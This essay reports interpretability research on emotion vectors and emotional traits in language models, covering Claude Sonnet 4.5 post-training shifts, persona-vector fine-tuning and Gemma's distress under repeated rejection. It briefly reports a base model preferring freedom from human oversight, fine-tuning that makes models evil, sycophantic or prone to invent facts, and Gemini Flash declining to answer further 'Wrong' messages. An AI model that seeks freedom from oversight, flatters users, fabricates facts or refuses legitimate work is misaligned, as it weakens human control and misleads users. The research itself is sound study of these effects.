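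How long a mood lasts can also depend on a trait. In the agents with an external emotional record, the current level of anger is a state, while the inertia setting is a disposition that determines how slowly anger fades. A calm agent can still have high inertia. A language model has no such explicit setting, so a similar tendency would have to come from its weights or its prompt.

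## Training that changes how readily a model enters emotional states

Training sets a model's weights, so it can change how easily an insult or a failure leads to an angry or gloomy reply. Researchers have measured such changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in small open models and in Google's Gemma. They did not need to find a separate direction for irritability or gloominess as a lasting trait, and one account of human personality suggests there may not be one.

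### A trait as a distribution of states

Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions*, describes three studies that followed people's everyday behaviour for two to three weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait, so even a shy person was sometimes outgoing. But each person's average was almost perfectly stable, and people also differed reliably in how much they varied around it. Fleeson treats a trait as a person's distribution of states over time, including its average and spread. An extravert, for example, spends more time in outgoing states than other people do. According to Harry and colleagues, differences between people typically account for only 20–40% of the variance in this kind of behaviour.

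A language model could have a trait in this sense with a single anger vector and no vector for irritability. Suppose researchers measure activation along the anger vector in three models:

| Model | Calm conversation | Provoking conversation | Average if half are provoking | Average if a tenth are provoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 |

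Model B is irritable. Provocation moves it much further along the anger vector than it moves A, because B's weights connect insults to that vector more strongly. Model C is a little angry all the time. When half the conversations are provoking, B and C have the same average anger reading, though B's readings vary more. These averages depend on how often users provoke the models, so a fair comparison has to put every model in the same situations.

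A distribution records only what happened. If nobody ever insulted A or B, their distributions would be identical, yet B would still be irritable, just as an undropped glass is still brittle. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Whole Trait Theory*, therefore add an explanatory part to traits, which includes the mechanisms that make people react differently to situations. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) draws on the same theory to write behaviour as

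Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. If we count a calm conversation as s(X) = 0, model B has the same τ as A but a larger response to provocation, while C has a higher τ and the same response as A. Training could change either one.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base version of Sonnet 4.5 with the finished model. They used neutral questions and emotionally challenging ones, such as how Claude feels about the possibility that Anthropic will retire it. For each question, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each of their 171 emotion vectors. They took the measurement at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. These are some of the averages over all the prompts:

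| Emotion vector | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| irritated | −0.026 | −0.031 | −0.005 |
| joyful | 0.015 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| cheerful | 0.014 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
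| playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |

The researchers describe this as a shift towards less pleasant and less intense emotions. The fall in intensity seems clearer than the fall in pleasantness, since "serene" rose along with "gloomy", while "spiteful" fell even more than "playful". English speakers use "cheerful" more often than "joyful" to describe character, but the two fell by similar amounts. That is unsurprising, because both vectors come from stories about a present feeling. Anger and irritation hardly changed, so there is little evidence from these prompts that post-training made the model more or less irritable.

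The team calculated each emotion's change separately for neutral and challenging prompts to see whether the shift depended on the situation. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.90. Post-training therefore raised and lowered much the same emotions for both kinds of prompt, which looks like a changed baseline, or a different τ.

However, a correlation does not measure the overall size of the changes. If three emotions changed by 2, 1 and −3 on neutral prompts and by 4, 2 and −6 on challenging ones, the correlation would be 1, even though every change was twice as large on the challenging prompts. In Sonnet 4.5, the changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts. This is weak evidence that post-training also made the model more reactive, because the two groups of prompts differed in subject as well as in how upsetting they were, and post-training may have taught the model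 particular answers to some of them.

Flattery is a likely example of training that changes a model's reaction to one kind of situation. When a user called the model "basically perfect", the base version responded as if flattered, while the post-trained version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. After post-training, activation on this prompt was lower along the "happy" and "jubilant" vectors and higher along the "uneasy" and "vulnerable" vectors. Training a model not to flatter users back could produce this change without making the model uneasy about anything else.

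Training can also change a model's disposition to choose one activity over another without much changing how readily it enters an emotional state. The base model preferred being free from human oversight to formatting data into tables, while the post-trained model ranked freedom from oversight far below formatting. Yet activation of the "hostile" vector on the words describing freedom from oversight was 0.012 before post-training and 0.011 after. The "blissful" vector became slightly less active on those words, but it did so for most other activities too.

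### Whether the same probes work before and after training

The comparison covers one model at one token position. Readings at that position mostly predict the tone of the reply, so they may be a poor measure of emotions later in a long answer. The researchers also used the same vectors for both versions of the model. If training had moved the direction that represents gloom, the reading might have changed because the vector no longer matched that direction, even if the model was no gloomier.

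Some evidence supports their assumption. When Sofroniew's team steered the base model with vectors from the post-trained one, its preferences changed in the expected way. The correlation between how well a vector predicted the base model's preferences and how much it shifted them was 0.87, compared with 0.85 in the post-trained model, so the vectors evidently had a similar function in both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly concluded that post-training open models changed how strongly they expressed a persona but did not erase the persona vectors formed during pretraining.

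*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The pattern of similarities among the 171 emotion vectors was almost the same before and after post-training, with agreement above 0.99. This is only limited evidence that the vectors themselves stayed the same, because they could all have rotated together. Rotation would preserve their similarities to one another, but a probe from one version would then give wrong readings on the other.

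Like Sofroniew's team, Hollowell also applied one set of probes to both versions of each model, using 500 neutral dialogues. The effect of post-training varied with model size. The changes in the smallest and middle models correlated at 0.54, but those in the largest correlated with the others at only 0.23 and 0.17. In the largest model, "reflective" was among the ten emotions that fell most, but it rose in Claude. The changes in Gemma were at most weakly related to those in Claude, so brooding does not seem to be a general result of post-training. The two studies used different prompts and token positions, which could explain some of the disagreement.

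### Fine-tuning that moves a model along a persona vector

Developers do not publish everything that goes into post-training, so it is hard to say which part of it changed Claude. Experiments with small datasets show cause and effect more clearly. In work that Anthropic summarises, Chen's team built datasets that made models more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to invent facts. Even a dataset of mathematics questions with mistaken answers increased all three traits. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow fault makes a model's character generally worse.

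The team measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved along the persona vectors. Both intended and unintended changes in behaviour correlated strongly with this movement (Anthropic). The team could also use the vectors to predict a change before training began, by comparing each dataset's replies with those the model would have written itself. If the dataset's replies average 6 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 2, the difference of 4 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic.

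This also worked on a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on samples with a large difference acquired more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and samples with a small or negative difference typically had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after another language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples looked harmless. For instance, answers to vague questions encouraged models to make things up.

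The team then tried two ways of countering these changes. Subtracting the persona vector after training reversed them but made the models less capable. Adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better, and Anthropic compares this method to a vaccine. In the example above, a push of 4 along the sycophancy vector would already bring the model's replies to the level of the training data. Training would then do little to change the weights toward flattery, and the model would return to about 2 when the researchers removed the push. In the experiments, this preventative steering limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on a standard test of knowledge.

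Preventative steering suggests that temporarily pushing a model along a vector can substitute for a lasting change in its weights. That makes sense if a trait consists partly in how readily the weights move the model along a direction it also uses for passing states. But the summaries describe overall shifts, which could come from either a raised baseline or a stronger reaction. A fine-tuned model that flatters everyone slightly could have the same average as one that flatters only users who seek approval. Measuring flattery separately for users who ask for praise and users who don't would distinguish the two.

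### Repeated rejection in Gemma and Gemini

*Gemma Needs Help*, by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), comes closer to the calm-against-provoked test. The researchers gave nine models tasks and then rejected their answers. In one puzzle, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without reaching 150 along the way. This is impossible, but the prompt claimed that a solution existed. Other tasks included naming the capital of France and answering requests from real users. Most rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right", but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

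Claude Sonnet 4 rated the negative emotion in 4,000 replies from each model on a scale of 0 to 10. A second judge rescored 260 of the replies, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.79. Across the evaluations, about 35% of replies from Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more. In the eight-turn conversations, replies from models outside the Gemma and Gemini families almost never scored that high.

The models also differed in how they expressed distress. Gemma 27B wrote about its own struggles, begged to stop and sometimes ended up producing rows of crying faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained coherent but apologised for its "astounding inability" to solve the puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely went beyond "ugh" or "argh". Qwen3 and Grok 4.1 could also use strong negative language, each scoring 7 at least once, but they did so far less often. In an earlier informal test, a small Microsoft model called Phi-4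 also expressed distress, though much of its text was garbled. Its average score reached 3.6 by the fifth turn, compared with 4.1 for Gemma, so the tendency isn't unique to Google's models.

Further tests changed what the model saw between attempts at the impossible puzzles:

| Conversation | Average frustration |
|---|---|
| Neutral messages such as "Continue" instead of rejections | stayed at about 1.7 |
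| Rejections, with the model's earlier replies removed | rose from 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Rejections, with its earlier replies visible | rose from 1.5 to 5.5 |
| The same history pasted into a single user message | reached 5.7 |

The first row is the calm condition. Gemma kept failing at the puzzle, but without rejection its frustration did not grow. On ordinary user requests followed by neutral messages, its frustration averaged only about 0.2. Gemma therefore fits model B better than model C.

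The second row shows that Gemma's own words account for much of the rise. Each distressed reply makes another more likely, so a small difference between two models on the first turn could become large by the eighth. The gap between Gemma and Claude after eight turns may exaggerate how differently they react to a single rejection. It is still a real difference in how they respond to repeated rejection, and many users would experience it that way.

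To find out when the tendency arose, the researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models are not trained to chat, so the team gave every model the beginning of a reply and let it continue. Gemma wrote the openings, and Claude paraphrased them to remove some of Gemma's style. The base models had broadly similar scores. When the opening was still neutral, Gemma became highly frustrated in 2% of continuations before post-training and 6% after. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Post-training therefore seems to have made Gemma easier to upset and the other two harder to upset, but the team had no access to Gemma's training data and could not identify the cause.

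### Making Gemma harder to upset

Telling Gemma to stay calm helped only partly. In three-turn conversations, reassuring messages lowered its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more.

The researchers next fine-tuned the model on 650 calm replies, but this did not reduce its distress. One version of the training increased it slightly, perhaps because the model learned to write much longer answers, which left more room for emotional remarks. Direct preference optimisation on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, all about number puzzles, cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions, hostile users and longer conversations. Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding.

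The researchers generated the calm replies in those pairs from conversations that included reassuring messages, then deleted those messages from the training data. One message described Gemma as "naturally calm and centered". Training thus made a temperament that had depended on the prompt part of the weights, and it remained when the prompt contained nothing about being calm.

The training affected how easily Gemma became distressed more than how well it recovered. The team gave the retrained model most of an extremely distressed reply and let it continue. In 38% of cases, the continuation still scored 5 or more, a lower rate than the original Gemma's but about the same as the base model's. People can differ in the same two ways, and a single score for "irritability" would hide the difference. One man may rarely lose his temper but stay angry for hours when he does, while another flares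 up easily and calms down within minutes.

### Whether the tendency is only a learned style

Gemma reliably becomes more distressed than most other models under the same provocation. The difference comes from its weights, appears across several kinds of task, and largely disappears when nobody rejects its answers. This tendency is a trait by the definition used for people and glasses. The evidence for it is also better than questionnaire scores, because the researchers measured behaviour directly. Questionnaire scores can change with the wording and often fail to predict behaviour.

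Soligo and her colleagues accept that their behavioural results cannot rule out role-play or "learned statistical patterns", so Gemma may only have learned to write in a distressed style. But a learned behaviour can still be a disposition, just as a man's habit of shouting at waiters is still a tendency of his if he learned it from his father.

A style that Gemma used everywhere would also have appeared when the user just wrote "Continue". The objection is stronger if it means that rejection makes Gemma use distressed words but changes nothing else. That narrow verbal habit would still be a trait, but calling it emotional instability would be an exaggeration.

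Two experiments on Gemma's internal layers suggest that the retraining changed more than its final choice of words. Retraining only the layers from 40 onwards did little to reduce distress, but retraining only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as retraining all of them. The researchers also measured how strongly the middle layers favoured words for each of six emotions. In the original Gemma, scores for negative emotions were already high before the reply expressed any. In the retrained model they were much lower, even when it processed the same distressed text.

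These measurements rely on emotional vocabulary, so a model that was only preparing to write "frustrated" might also score highly. The results suggest that the training did more than filter the output, but they do not show that the distress affects judgement or effort. The researchers mostly saw self-criticism, with a few exceptions, such as when Gemini Flash told a user that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong". A better test would be to reject several of Gemma's answers, give it a new puzzle that it can solve, and see whether it gives up sooner than it does after neutral messages.

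Even if Gemma's distress affects its behavior, in a person it would look more like neuroticism than irritability. In a separate evaluation, another model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration in open conversation, and Gemma scored highest on every emotion except anger. It also blames itself when users reject its work.
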